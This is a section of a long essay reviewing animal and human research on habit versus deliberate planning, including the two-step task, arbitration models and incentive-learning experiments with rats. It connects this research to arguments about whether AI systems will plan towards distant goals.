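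The hidden run influenced these choices, and a model in which its influence grew with the number of repetitions fitted them better than one in which it stayed constant. But people used the run when it led to the better target and suppressed it when it led to the worse one, all within 600 milliseconds. This is evidence against the view that habit takes over whenever there is no time to think.

It is less clear how much the players planned. The good positions stayed the same through 6,720 trials over two days, so choosing them could itself have become a well-practised response. Wagner and colleagues model the "goal-directed" part of the mind as a learner that stores a value for each position and updates it from reward, which many other researchers would call habitual. The experiment may therefore show one learned tendency correcting another.

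The time-pressure studies give the heuristic side reliable evidence about people's first reactions. This evidence explains slips, such as reaching for a light switch in its old place after an electrician has moved it. It has little bearing on decisions that take an evening or a year, and the catastrophe argument is about an AI system's decisions of that kind. People under time pressure are more like a language model that has to answer at once than one that can write out its reasoning first.

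### The two-step task

A devaluation test gives one result per person, after training. In 2011 Daw and colleagues introduced a task that estimates how much a person plans from one choice to the next, and it became the standard laboratory measure. Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, used a version with 201 rounds. In each round, the player picks one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets and picks one of the two aliens there, which gives or takes away points. The number of points each alien gives or takes changes gradually, so the player has to keep learning.

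In Daw's design, each ship flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent of the time. Suppose the green ship usually flies to the red planet and the blue ship to the purple one. A player takes the green ship, lands on the purple planet, and wins. A model-free learner credits the choice of ship for the win, so it takes the green ship again. A planner infers that the purple planet is now worth visiting and switches to the blue ship, which goes there more often. Both strategies favour the same ship after a usual flight, so only rare flights distinguish them.

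| Last round | Model-free learner tends to take | Planner tends to take |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, reward | The same ship | The same ship |
| Usual planet, no reward | The other ship | The other ship |
| Rare planet, reward | The same ship | The other ship |
| Rare planet, no reward | The other ship | The same ship |

Real players fall between the two columns. Daw and colleagues therefore gave each option a value that blends the two strategies:

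*Q* = *w* × *Q*(model-based) + (1 − *w*) × *Q*(model-free)

A player with *w* = 1 only plans, and one with *w* = 0 only repeats choices that were rewarded. In a simple example, all values start at 0, the win is worth 1 point, and both strategies move their estimates halfway towards each new outcome. After the rare flight and the win, the purple alien is worth 0.5. The model-free value is 0.5 for the green ship and 0 for the blue one. The planner multiplies the alien's value by the chance of reaching it, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for green and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for blue. A player with *w* = 0.63, the average that Ebrahimi and colleagues found, values the green ship at 0.63 × 0.15 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.28 and the blue one at 0.63 × 0.35 = 0.22. She still slightly prefers green, although she plans more than she repeats. In this example, she would prefer blue only if *w* were above about 0.71.

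Many studies have found a mixture of habit and planning, and the weight seems to reflect something real about people. Ebrahimi and colleagues followed 67 people with alcohol use disorder for up to a year, asking them by smartphone what they drank and whether they meant to cut down. Those who had planned more in the spaceship game were better at drinking less when they intended to, though their disorder was no less severe at the start. To someone who thinks that people are part habit and part planner, a typical weight of about 0.6 looks like a direct measurement of that mixture.

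Two criticisms make that reading hard to defend. Feher da Silva and Hare showed in 2020 that the result depends on how well people understand the game. Participants given fuller instructions planned almost all the time and showed little or no model-free behaviour. They also showed that a pure planner with a mistaken idea of the game can produce the mixed pattern. For instance, a player who believes that her choice of ship affects how generous the aliens are will choose the green ship again after it leads to a win, which would be sensible if she were right. The task would record that choice as habit.

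Akam, Costa and Dayan had pointed out an error in the other direction in 2015. After many rounds, a player may learn a rule such as "if the last win was on the purple planet, take the blue ship; if the last win was on the red planet, take the green ship". She can follow this rule without predicting anything, yet her choices will look like the planner's in the table. Their simulations showed that such strategies can be mistaken for planning even under more refined analyses. The rule is an amortised policy in Millidge's sense, because the work of relating ships to planets is done during learning and not when the player chooses.

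The first criticism means that the two-step task can make people look more habitual than they are, and the second means that it can make them look more like planners than they are. Neither criticism gives the size of the error, so a weight of 0.6 cannot serve as an estimate of how much of human choice is planning. Wagner and colleagues raise a separate problem with the formula itself. If the brain always computed both values before blending them, a habitual choice would take as long as a planned one, but habitual choices are faster.

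The model-free part of the blend may also not be habit at all. Petrie, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence*, note that most studies with the two-step task have found no connection between model-free choice and the usual signs of habit, such as insensitivity to devaluation. In the smartphone study, model-free learning was even associated with goal-directed behaviour. In Petrie's own data, from 217 people aged 10 to 32, those who scored high on planning also tended to score high on model-free choice, and both rose with age. If the two were competing for control of the same choices, we would expect higher scores on one to go with lower scores on the other.

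### Habits that come from repetition alone

Such difficulties fit the view of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig that habit comes from repetition alone. In *Habits without values* (2019) they gave this view a formula. Each action in a situation has a habit strength *H*, which changes after every choice:

new *H* = old *H* + *a* × (choice − old *H*)

Here *a* is a learning rate, and "choice" is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for the actions it passed up. The formula has the same form as the one for a cached value, but leaves out reward. For a rat whose every press earns a pellet worth 1, the two formulas give the same numbers. At a learning rate of 0.1, both values are 0.96 after 30 presses. If the pellets then stop and the rat presses ten more times, the cached value drops to 0.33 because the presses no longer earn pellets, while the habit strength rises to 0.99 because the rat has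 kept repeating the action. Habit strength falls only when the rat does something else.

Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2017), in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, describe two animal results that favour repetition over cached values as an explanation of habit. In contingency degradation, the test with free food, a learner with cached values should gradually press the lever less, because some of the free food arrives while the animal is grooming or standing up and makes those activities look rewarding. Animals with a settled habit keep pressing. In the second test, food comes only if the animal refrains from pressing. The cached value of a press should then collapse, but habitual animals are slow to stop pressing. Pauli and colleagues favour combining the two kinds of learning.

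Two studies measure habit in people by counting repeated actions. Petrie and colleagues count how often a player repeats her choice of ship, whatever happened in the last round. Wagner and colleagues count how often a player has followed a given pair of key presses with the same third one. If she has done so 90 times out of 100, the habit has a strength of 0.9.

The bracket in Miller's formula is the gap between what the agent did and what it usually does in that situation, a kind of surprise. In 2025 Greenstreet and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the brains of mice produce a similar signal. The mice learned to move one way or the other depending on a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum tracked how unexpected a movement was after a given sound, regardless of how rewarding it had been. The researchers called this an action prediction error, to distinguish it from the reward prediction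 error that dopamine carries elsewhere in the striatum. Interfering with the signal changed what the mice learned. But their modelling also showed that an action prediction error cannot teach a mouse which movement earns a reward. The mouse must first learn the right choice from reward, and repetition then strengthens it.

This is the best evidence so far that habit has its own way of learning, and it comes from mice in a simple task. It supports the view that habit is a separate system, but one that depends on another process, because a learner that only repeats its past actions cannot find out which are worth repeating. This dependence weakens the claim that people are mostly heuristic, even if most of what they do is habit, because something sensitive to outcomes had to select the actions that became habits. That selection need not have involved planning, since the mice could have found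 the right movement by trial and error, using cached values.

Some researchers doubt that the brain separates habit from deliberate choice so neatly. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* (O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer model of the brain in which one set of circuits suggests an action and another accepts or rejects it. When the matter is urgent or unimportant, the second set accepts the first suggestion, and the result looks like a habit. When more is at stake, the model predicts what the suggested action would lead to, and may reject it and consider another. Planning in this model is a series of quick judgements. The model shows that one system could produce both kinds of behaviour, but not that the brain works this way. If it does, someone described as "mostly heuristic" usually accepts her first idea, but may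 still be able to examine it.

Miller's formula closely resembles the way developers train a language model to imitate text. Each training step makes the word that actually came next more probable and the alternatives less so, without using any reward. Reinforcement training instead strengthens a response according to how well it scored. If habit is what repetition alone produces, training on text is the stage that resembles habit formation. However, the habits a model acquires at that stage come from what people have repeated, including their routines for planning.

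## When the brain plans and when it relies on habit

People spend much of the day on routines, but that would matter little to the dispute about AI if they reliably planned their important choices. Someone who makes breakfast out of habit may still think hard before agreeing to an operation. Since 2005, researchers have proposed several rules for how the brain selects between habit and planning. The rules differ in what triggers planning, and under some of them a person can act from habit even when a choice matters a great deal.

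### Trusting the more certain estimate

Nathaniel Daw's lecture slides, *Multiple decision making systems*, summarise experiments in which rats with brain damage lost one kind of control and kept the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum learn to press a lever normally but never form a habit, so they remain sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Rats with damage to prefrontal areas or to the neighbouring inner part of the striatum behave habitually even after little training. A healthy rat has both kinds of control, and they can conflict over whether to press a lever that used to bring good food.

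In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the planning and habit systems each estimate what an action is worth and how far off that estimate might be, and that the more certain system controls behavior. The habit system's cached values are unreliable at first because they come from little experience, but they improve with practice. The planning system makes better use of the same experience, but its estimates always contain some error because it cannot follow every possible sequence of events to the end.

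Suppose the planner's estimate is typically off by 0.5, however long the rat practises, and the cached value is off by 4 divided by the square root of the number of presses. After 16 presses the cached value is off by 1, so the planner controls the rat's behaviour. After 64 presses the two are equally reliable. After 256 the cached value is off by 0.25, so the habit system takes control. Poisoning the food while the lever is away does not increase the habit system's uncertainty, so the rat keeps pressing, as Adams's well-trained rats did.

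The rule also explains why practice sometimes fails to produce habits. If the world keeps changing, cached values never become reliable. Dolan and Dayan's 2013 review, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, suggests that this is why planning stayed dominant in an experiment with mazes that kept changing.

However, the 2005 model has the same flaw as the blending formula for the two-step task. The planner and the habit system both evaluate every option, so relying on habit saves no time. But as a movement becomes well trained, brain activity shifts from the prefrontal cortex and caudate to motor areas. The planner seems to stop working on the problem, so a model needs a rule for when to start it.

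### Weighing the gain from thinking against its cost

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray put forward such a rule in 2011, in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. An animal should plan only if it expects to gain more from thinking than it could earn by acting from habit in the same time. In their model, the habit system stores a range of possible values for each action, with a probability for each. Planning is useful only if it changes the choice, which can happen in two ways. An option that looked worse may turn out to be the best, or the option that looked best may turn out to be worse than the next one. For an option that currently looks worse, the rule is

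gain = true value − cached value of the best option, if this is above 0, and otherwise 0

expected gain = the average of these gains, weighted by their probabilities

plan if expected gain > average reward per second × seconds of thought

Suppose an animal is choosing between two options with cached values of 10 and 9. There is a 25 per cent chance that planning would show the second option to be worth 13, and otherwise it is worth less than 10. The expected gain from planning is 0.25 × (13 − 10) = 0.75. If planning takes two seconds and the animal usually gets 0.2 units of reward per second, it gives up 0.4 units by planning, so planning is worthwhile. If it usually gets 0.5 units per second, it gives up 1.0, which is more than the expected gain. Practice makes the cached values more certain. If practice cuts the chance that the second option is worth 13 to 5 per cent, the expected gain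 falls to 0.15, and planning is not worthwhile at either rate.

| Chance that the second option is worth 13 | Expected gain | Average reward per second | Cost of two seconds | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Planning |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Habit |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Habit |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Habit |

Brain recordings suggest that conscious step-by-step simulation takes about 0.8 seconds per step, according to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a February 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues. At that rate, a person could simulate only two or three steps in two seconds.

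Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray simulated rats that had 40 or 240 training trials before the devaluation. The rats with 40 trials were still planning and changed their behaviour at once. The rats with 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100 and kept pressing the lever. No food arrived during the test, though, so their average reward fell towards zero and they had little to lose by taking time to plan. After a delay they began to plan again and pressed less. The model therefore predicts that a well-trained rat will hesitate some way into the test. The 2005 model does not predict this. Real rats pause at a fork in a maze and look from one side to the other, and they do this less as they learn the maze.

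The rule can also explain why rats with long practice on two levers, each earning a different but equally attractive food, stay sensitive to devaluation. When two options have nearly the same value, even a small correction could reverse the choice, so planning stays worthwhile. If one food were clearly better, the 2011 rule predicts that habit would take over, while the 2005 rule predicts continued planning. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray knew of no experiment that had tested this.

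Their account of dopamine is less well supported. They assume that the steady background level of dopamine tracks the average reward rate, so raising it should make people expect to lose more reward while they think, and so encourage habit. But *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) cites a study in which a drug that boosts dopamine made people plan more. That is only one study, and a drug that acts throughout the brain may change more than an estimate of the reward rate.

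The rule calculates the expected gain from planning using only cached values, so information held only in the planning system cannot trigger planning. If the cached values are wrong but have little uncertainty, as with the poisoned food, the animal acts out of habit. Under this rule, people plan when past experience leaves them in doubt, which is not always when a lot is at stake.

The model also assumes that planning reveals the true value of an option. This assumption fails for a beginner who knows nothing about the task and so gains nothing from planning. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray concede this but argue that people usually learn something useful beforehand, by looking around or being told.

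### Signals of reliability in the prefrontal cortex

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty proposed in 2014 that the brain tracks how well the planning and model-free systems have been predicting. The planning system predicts which situation will follow an action, so it makes an error when an action leads to an unexpected situation. The model-free system's errors are reward prediction errors. The smaller a system's recent errors, the more reliable the arbitrator, which weighs the two systems, judges it to be, and the more weight it gets. As Kool and colleagues describe the model, it also includes a slight bias toward the model-free system, to allow for the effort of planning, and it sets one weight for each system instead of choosing between them separately for every action.

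This rule predicts that people will rely more on habit when actions stop leading where they used to, and more on planning when the rewards change but the routes to them stay predictable. In brain scans, activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, tracked the reliability of both systems. A 2019 follow-up, *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, found the same signals. Activity there was most closely related to the reliability of whichever system was doing better on that trial.

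An arbitrator that picks the better system would need such a signal, but a brain area can carry a signal without using it to decide anything. Changing the activity and watching what people do would give stronger evidence. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) used magnetic pulses to disrupt a different part of the prefrontal cortex while people played a version of the spaceship game. Disrupting the right side made people less likely to plan, while disrupting the left side did so only in people with poor working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). Planning therefore depends on these areas, but they may do the planning without deciding when to plan.

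Balleine and Dezfouli consider it unknown whether an arbitrator in the brain regulates the habitual and goal-directed systems, and they describe an older account that doesn't need one. On that account, practice strengthens the connection between situation and response until it outweighs what the animal knows about the outcome. Behavior then becomes habitual as if an arbitrator had chosen to hand over control, though the account doesn't include one.

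The 2019 study also found that people planned more as the task became more complex, but went back to model-free choice when it was both complex and uncertain. This counts against the idea that people plan when a decision matters, since choices between medical treatments or careers are often both complex and uncertain. People may well be right not to rely on planning in such cases, because planning with a poor model of the world can work worse than habit.

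### Planning more when it pays

If effort limits planning, a second task should make people more habitual. Otto and colleagues tested this in 2013 by having participants remember two numbers during some rounds of the two-step task. The numbers differed in value and in printed size, and participants later had to report which side the larger one had appeared on. On those rounds they relied strongly on model-free choice and showed almost no sign of planning.

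People also tend to choose tasks that take less mental effort, though they will accept harder ones for enough money. Kool and colleagues therefore propose that the brain weighs the reward each system brings in a given task against the effort of planning.

The usual two-step task cannot test this, because planning brings players almost no extra reward. Kool and colleagues simulated players with every mixture of planning and model-free choice, and all of them earned about the same. The aliens' chances of giving a reward change too slowly, and stay too close together, for the choice of ship to matter much. Players also learn little about those chances from a single win or loss, and the ships sometimes land on the wrong planet.

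They designed a new version in which planning earns more points. Each round starts with one of two pairs of ships, chosen at random. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple one. Each planet has a single alien, whose reward varies between −4 and +5 points. Suppose a player takes a ship from the first pair to the red planet and wins 5 points. If the next round offers the second pair, a planner picks the ship that goes to the red planet. A model-free learner has learned a high value only for the ship it took, so the win doesn't help it choose.

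The analysis covered 381 people, about half of whom played each version. The median weight on planning was 0.27 in the old game and 0.48 in the new one. Planning did not predict earnings in the old game (a correlation of 0.10) but did in the new one (0.55). In the new game, a pure planner would earn an estimated 1.25 points per round and a purely model-free player 0.58, whereas both would earn about 0.52 in the old one.

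People therefore planned more when it earned them more, but the new game also differed in other ways. It had losses as well as wins, and either the losses or the fixed flights might have prompted people to think harder without weighing costs and benefits. Kool, Gershman and Cushman tested this in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017) by telling players at the start of each round whether the prizes would be normal or five times as large. Larger prizes led players to plan more in the new game, where planning earned more, but made no difference in the old one. Players were therefore not just thinking harder whenever more money was involved.

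Neither the 2005 nor the 2014 rule can explain this, because larger prizes do not make either system's predictions more accurate. The 2011 rule can partly explain it. In the worked example, multiplying the prizes by five for one round would raise the expected gain from 0.75 to 3.75 but would hardly change the cost of time, which depends on average earnings over many rounds. But the rule assumes that planning always reveals the true values, so it also predicts more planning in the old game.

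If calculating costs and benefits is itself demanding, an arbitrator would also have to decide whether that calculation is worth doing, and so on without end. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray reply that their formula for the expected gain is simple and takes little time to compute compared with planning. Kool and colleagues suggest instead that the brain learns from experience how rewarding planning has been in a task, much as a model-free learner learns the value of a lever. The brain would then decide whether to plan using something like a cached value. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) accepts the broader idea that uncertainty and effort affect the choice of system through one calculation of costs and benefits.

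This is the best evidence that people plan when it matters, but the stakes were tiny. Players in the 2016 experiment earned one cent for every two points, and they had many rounds in which to discover whether planning helped. Someone who decides only once in her life whether to sell the family farm has no such practice and would have to rely on what she has learned from other kinds of decisions.

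### Planning a few steps and then trusting habit

So far, each rule has either chosen one system or blended two finished estimates. A person can also combine them within a single thought. A driver may work out the next two junctions and then rely on her general sense of how long the ring road takes. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit":

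value of an action = rewards predicted for the first *k* steps + cached value of the situation reached after *k* steps

Suppose a person plans *k* steps ahead and relies on cached values after that. With *k* = 0 she acts from habit alone, and with a large enough *k* she plans everything. With *k* = 2, if she foresees rewards of 1 and 2 in the next two steps and the situation after that has a cached value of 5, the action is worth 1 + 2 + 5 = 8.

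To test whether people do this, Keramati and colleagues added a third stage to the two-step task. Each of the first two choices usually led to one place and sometimes to another, and only one of four final places held a reward. The reward stayed in the same place for about five rounds and then moved. After a win, the three strategies would lead to different first choices in the next round.

| Moves in the last round, which ended in a win | Habit only | One step of planning, then cached values | Full planning |
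|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, then usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, then rare | Repeat | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare, then usual | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one step of planning followed by cached values best explained the first choice. The hurried group planned less far ahead, but neither group relied on habit alone. The second choice was only one step from the end, so people could either plan that step or use habit. Habit had a weight of 0.37 in the group with more time and 0.59 in the hurried group. The groups were small, but the results suggest that time pressure often shortens people's plans without eliminating them.

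It also helps explain a result from the original two-step study. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues expected a signal in the lower part of the striatum to reflect only model-free predictions. The signal reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in about the same proportions as people's choices did. That would be surprising if two separate systems competed, but less so if planning and cached values contribute to one estimate.

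People also save effort by pruning, which means abandoning a line of thought early because it looks unpromising. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a task in which every move won or lost points, and the best route included large losses that led to bigger gains. People considered several routes but pruned the unpromising ones. Someone who drops a route as soon as it loses 70 points will not see that the next move wins 100. In another task, people traced a path through discs that scrolled down a screen, trying to touch the largest ones. When they had to save effort, they looked fewer steps ahead or revised their plan less often, but they were no less careful about the steps they did consider.

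This matters for the catastrophe argument because an agent that plans a few steps and then relies on cached values can still work towards something distant. A chess player who looks three moves ahead for a strong position is working towards checkmate, even though she hasn't found a way to it. But if her sense of what makes a position strong is wrong, calculating the three moves more carefully will not correct it.

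Planning far ahead is difficult even in simple games. In 4-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion possible positions, far too many to search in full. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) built a model of how people play it. The model scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row. It then explores the most promising moves first and prunes the weak ones. It also leaves out some patterns at random, as a distracted person would.

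In model fits to individual players, experts looked further ahead than novices and overlooked fewer patterns. Practice had improved both their search and their quick judgements. In rats, practice can turn lever pressing into a habit, but the lever is the same every time, whereas a 4-in-a-row player keeps meeting new positions.

Chess players have argued for decades about whether search or pattern recognition matters more. In 1946, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in how strong and weak players searched, though strong players were much better at remembering positions. In other studies, time pressure or counting backwards hurt experts' play more than novices', which suggests that search does matter. One compromise is that players go from novice to expert through better search, then from expert to grandmaster through better pattern recognition. Kuperwajs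 and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a model of the steps people take when they plan in chess.

Chess also offers evidence on arbitration outside the laboratory. Researchers took positions from 12.5 million online games and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how much a player would gain by searching further instead of playing the move that looked best at first. People spent more time on positions where search would help more, and strong players showed this pattern more strongly. This supports the cost-benefit view with real decisions that people cared about. But the players had usually seen thousands of positions before, and may have learned from them when to think.

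Planning can also shape habits. In 1990 Richard Sutton described Dyna, a program that uses its model of the world to simulate experiences, from which a model-free learner learns. The learner can improve without acting, and it doesn't need to plan when it chooses. Something similar may happen when people rest or sleep, because hippocampal cells that represent places replay earlier patterns of activity during those periods. A fast response may therefore draw on earlier planning.

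### Two opposite predictions about AI

The arbitration rules support two opposite predictions about AI. Both are extrapolations, because the experiments were on people and animals, and the rules assume an agent that can already plan.

The first prediction is that agents will plan more when thinking loses them little reward and when tasks are new. In the worked example, an animal earning 0.5 per second gave up 1.0 by thinking for two seconds. A system that did the same thinking a hundred times faster would give up only 0.01, so planning would still be worthwhile after practice had cut its expected gain to 0.15. New tasks also favour planning, because cached values are uncertain there and planning has more to correct. But the reward lost by thinking depends on what else the agent could be doing. If the faster system also earned a hundred times as much per second, it would again give up 1.0.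 A company with more customers than computing power might therefore prefer its AI system to answer from habit.

The opposite prediction is that repeated practice will favour habit. AI systems train on far more examples than any rat or person, so their stored responses should become very reliable. Under both the 2005 and the 2011 rule, habit would then control behaviour.

Human evidence suggests that whether people plan or rely on habit depends on how varied their practice is. Velázquez-Vargas, Daw and Taylor (2024), in *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning*, had 32 people steer a cursor across a grid with three keys, which moved it right, up and to the left, or down and to the left. Half practised one route and half practised four. After 260 trials, both groups did equally well on the routes they knew. With new starting points and targets, the one-route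 group did much worse at first, while the four-route group did about as well as before. During practice, the four-route group had also more often chosen moves that took the cursor visibly away from the target but shortened the route, which is a sign of planning. In later experiments, a short period of varied practice early on helped people who trained on one route do better on new ones.

An AI system trained on millions of varied problems may therefore resemble the people with four routes more than an overtrained rat. It could also act from habit on the requests it has handled most often and plan on unusual ones. Developers would then see the least planning in routine tests, which mostly cover common requests.

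## Where the goals of deliberate planning come from

The formula for the planned value of a lever press takes the worth of the food as given. Where that worth comes from matters to the dispute about AI. If people's plans all serve one stable objective, a trained system that begins to plan may well have one too. But if people plan for a changing set of learned wants, better planning might only make such a system better at achieving whatever goals it has at the time.

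### Wants that rats have to learn

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that a rat can plan with out-of-date wants, in a classic experiment that Byrnes describes in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). Hungry rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, disconnected the lever and the chain, and counted how often the rats tried each. Although sugar water is more useful to a thirsty rat than a pellet, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

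Other rats first had some sessions with no lever or chain, in which they received pellets and sugar water from time to time. Those that were hungry during these sessions later behaved like the first group, while those that were thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain in the final test. The thirsty rats had learned by drinking sugar water that it is especially good for a thirsty animal, which psychologists call incentive learning.

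Rats also have to learn what food is worth when they are full. Balleine reported in 1992 that rats trained while hungry kept pressing a lever at a high rate when full, unless they had already eaten the food on a full stomach. Suppose a rat stores a separate value for a pellet in each bodily state in which it has eaten one. If it has eaten pellets only when hungry and stored a value of 1, it uses that value when full too, so the planned value of a press is still 1 × 1 = 1. After it eats a few pellets on a full stomach, it stores a lower value for that state, say 0.1, and the planned value falls to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The rat learned this without pressing the lever, so the drop in pressing is not a habit wearing off.

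A full rat that keeps pressing the lever may therefore be planning with an outdated value for the food. Adams and Dickinson avoided this problem because their rats had already refused the poisoned pellets before the lever came back. An experimenter who changes an outcome's value without letting the animal experience the outcome again could easily mistake planning for habit.

Incentive learning sometimes happens by accident in ordinary life. When Shipley and Colwill repeated the thirst experiment in 1996 with weaker sugar water, their rats adjusted at once, and Dickinson and Balleine then got the same result. Their explanation is that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. Byrnes sees incentive learning in his children, who get grumpy after missing a meal and are astonished at the first bite by how much they wanted food.

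### A cue that became attractive overnight

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, reported a result that seems to contradict all this. They fitted rats with a tube that led into the mouth. Sometimes a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and the tube then squirted in salt solution about three times as strong as seawater. The rats soon turned away whenever this lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar solution, and the rats approached and nibbled that lever. Nothing followed a third lever.

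After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The rats had always got enough salt from their food, so this state was new to them. The next day the levers came out again, but no solution followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. The rats did not taste the salt solution in their new state until later that day, and tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. After several days with free access to salt, the lever partly repelled them again.

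A learner with cached values could not have behaved like this, because every value it had stored for the salt lever was bad. A planner that relies on remembering how good an outcome was in the past would also have failed, since the rats remembered the salt only as disgusting. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have predicted the saltiness itself, separately from how nasty it had tasted, and combined that prediction with the current state of their bodies.

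The experiment shows that a want can reverse without experience of the new outcome. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the rats were not choosing a means to an end. The lever was not salty, and pressing it had never produced salt. The rats approached it because of a Pavlovian response, which a cue triggers whether or not the response achieves anything. Dayan and Berridge suggest that cues can change in value immediately, while deliberate choice may require an animal to taste the outcome again.

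Dayan and Berridge also suggest a different explanation for rats that keep pressing after long training. With practice, the rat's prediction may blur from "this pellet" to "something tasty". If the experimenters then make the pellet repellent, the rat still expects something tasty and keeps pressing. Dayan and Berridge compare this to someone who smells cooking in the street near lunchtime and feels hungry without knowing what the food is. New information can help distinguish a blurred prediction from a cached value. If the person reads that street food in London is unhygienic, the smell may tempt them less there, whereas a cached value would not change until they had eaten some. If Dayan and Berridge are right, some behaviour that looks habitual has a vague goal.

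### Two routes to a new want

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two experiments using his model of learned thought assessors and innate circuits. In this model, one large assessor estimates how good a thought is overall, while many small ones predict particular bodily events, such as a salty taste. A change in the body can affect motivation through either kind.

The overall estimate reflects that sugar water is good for a thirsty animal only after experience. The innate circuits already contain the rule that salt is good for an animal that lacks it, so they need only a signal that salt is coming. In the salt experiment the lever provided that signal, because it stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came the moment it withdrew. In the other experiment the rat had to press the lever, walk to the drink, open a flap and then drink. Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily events fade quickly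 over such delays, while the overall estimate extends much further ahead.

Balleine's 1992 study supports this. The full rats that kept pressing the lever did not open the flap to get the food. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed the lever slowly but opened the flap often. Opening the flap comes just before eating, so on Byrnes's account the prediction of food was still strong enough at that point to reach the innate circuits.

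A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas is more telling. One door in the cage led to salt water and another to plain water. Pressing a lever opened the salt-water door for some rats and the plain-water door for the rest, while the other door opened by itself from time to time. The experimenters then sealed the doors and made all the rats short of salt. Both groups pressed the lever equally often, though it had given only one of them salt. The shortage of salt did make the rats press more, as did having met more salt water in training. Byrnes explains that the cage itself led the rats to expect salt, which excited them, and that the lever was an obvious thing to act on. Anyone who watched only one group would have seen rats that needed salt pressing a lever more, and would probably have called the behavior purposeful.

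Dickinson had an experience of this kind on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit at the stalls, and by the time he put some in his mouth, he was gagging.

In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. After that morning, the thought of watermelon would probably have made Dickinson feel sick, so in people some bodily predictions do affect distant plans. Byrnes also mentions rival explanations of the salt result. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt when young and learned from faintly salty feed a rule that extended to the strong solution.

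### One objective behind changing wants

The salt rats may not have needed a model of the world at all. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, describe a learner that stores several cached values for each situation, one for each type of reward, and weights them by what the body needs now:

value of a situation = the sum, over reward types, of present need × learned value for that type

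Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of 1 for salt and 0 for everything else. If the weight on salt is −1 in a well-fed rat, the lever is worth −1. If an injection changes the weight to +1, the lever is immediately worth +1, though the rat has learned nothing new and looked no further ahead. Millidge and colleagues point out that even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to the state of their bodies. In what they call a preliminary test, they reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey and found that some responded more to signs of food and others to signs of juice.

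Dopamine responses also change with need in rats. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that the response to a food cue fell soon after rats had eaten their fill, with no new pairing of the cue and the food. The thirst experiment is harder for the model to explain. If the rats had stored a separate value for fluid, thirst should have increased it at once, and they should have preferred the lever for sugar water without any further learning.

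An animal's wants can change with its needs while its objective stays fixed. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models salt appetite with a learner that tracks how far the body is from balance. In models of this kind, an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to balance. Suppose the right level of salt is 100 and a mouthful adds 10. At a level of 80, the mouthful cuts the gap from 20 to 10, a reward of 10, so the rat seeks salt. At a level of 100, it opens a gap of 10, a penalty of 10, so the same rule leads the rat to avoid salt.

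All the results about salt are therefore compatible with the view that planning serves one objective. But an animal can satisfy the objective of keeping its body in balance, and then it stops. The argument for AI catastrophe is about a system that always has a use for more resources.

### Values learned through language

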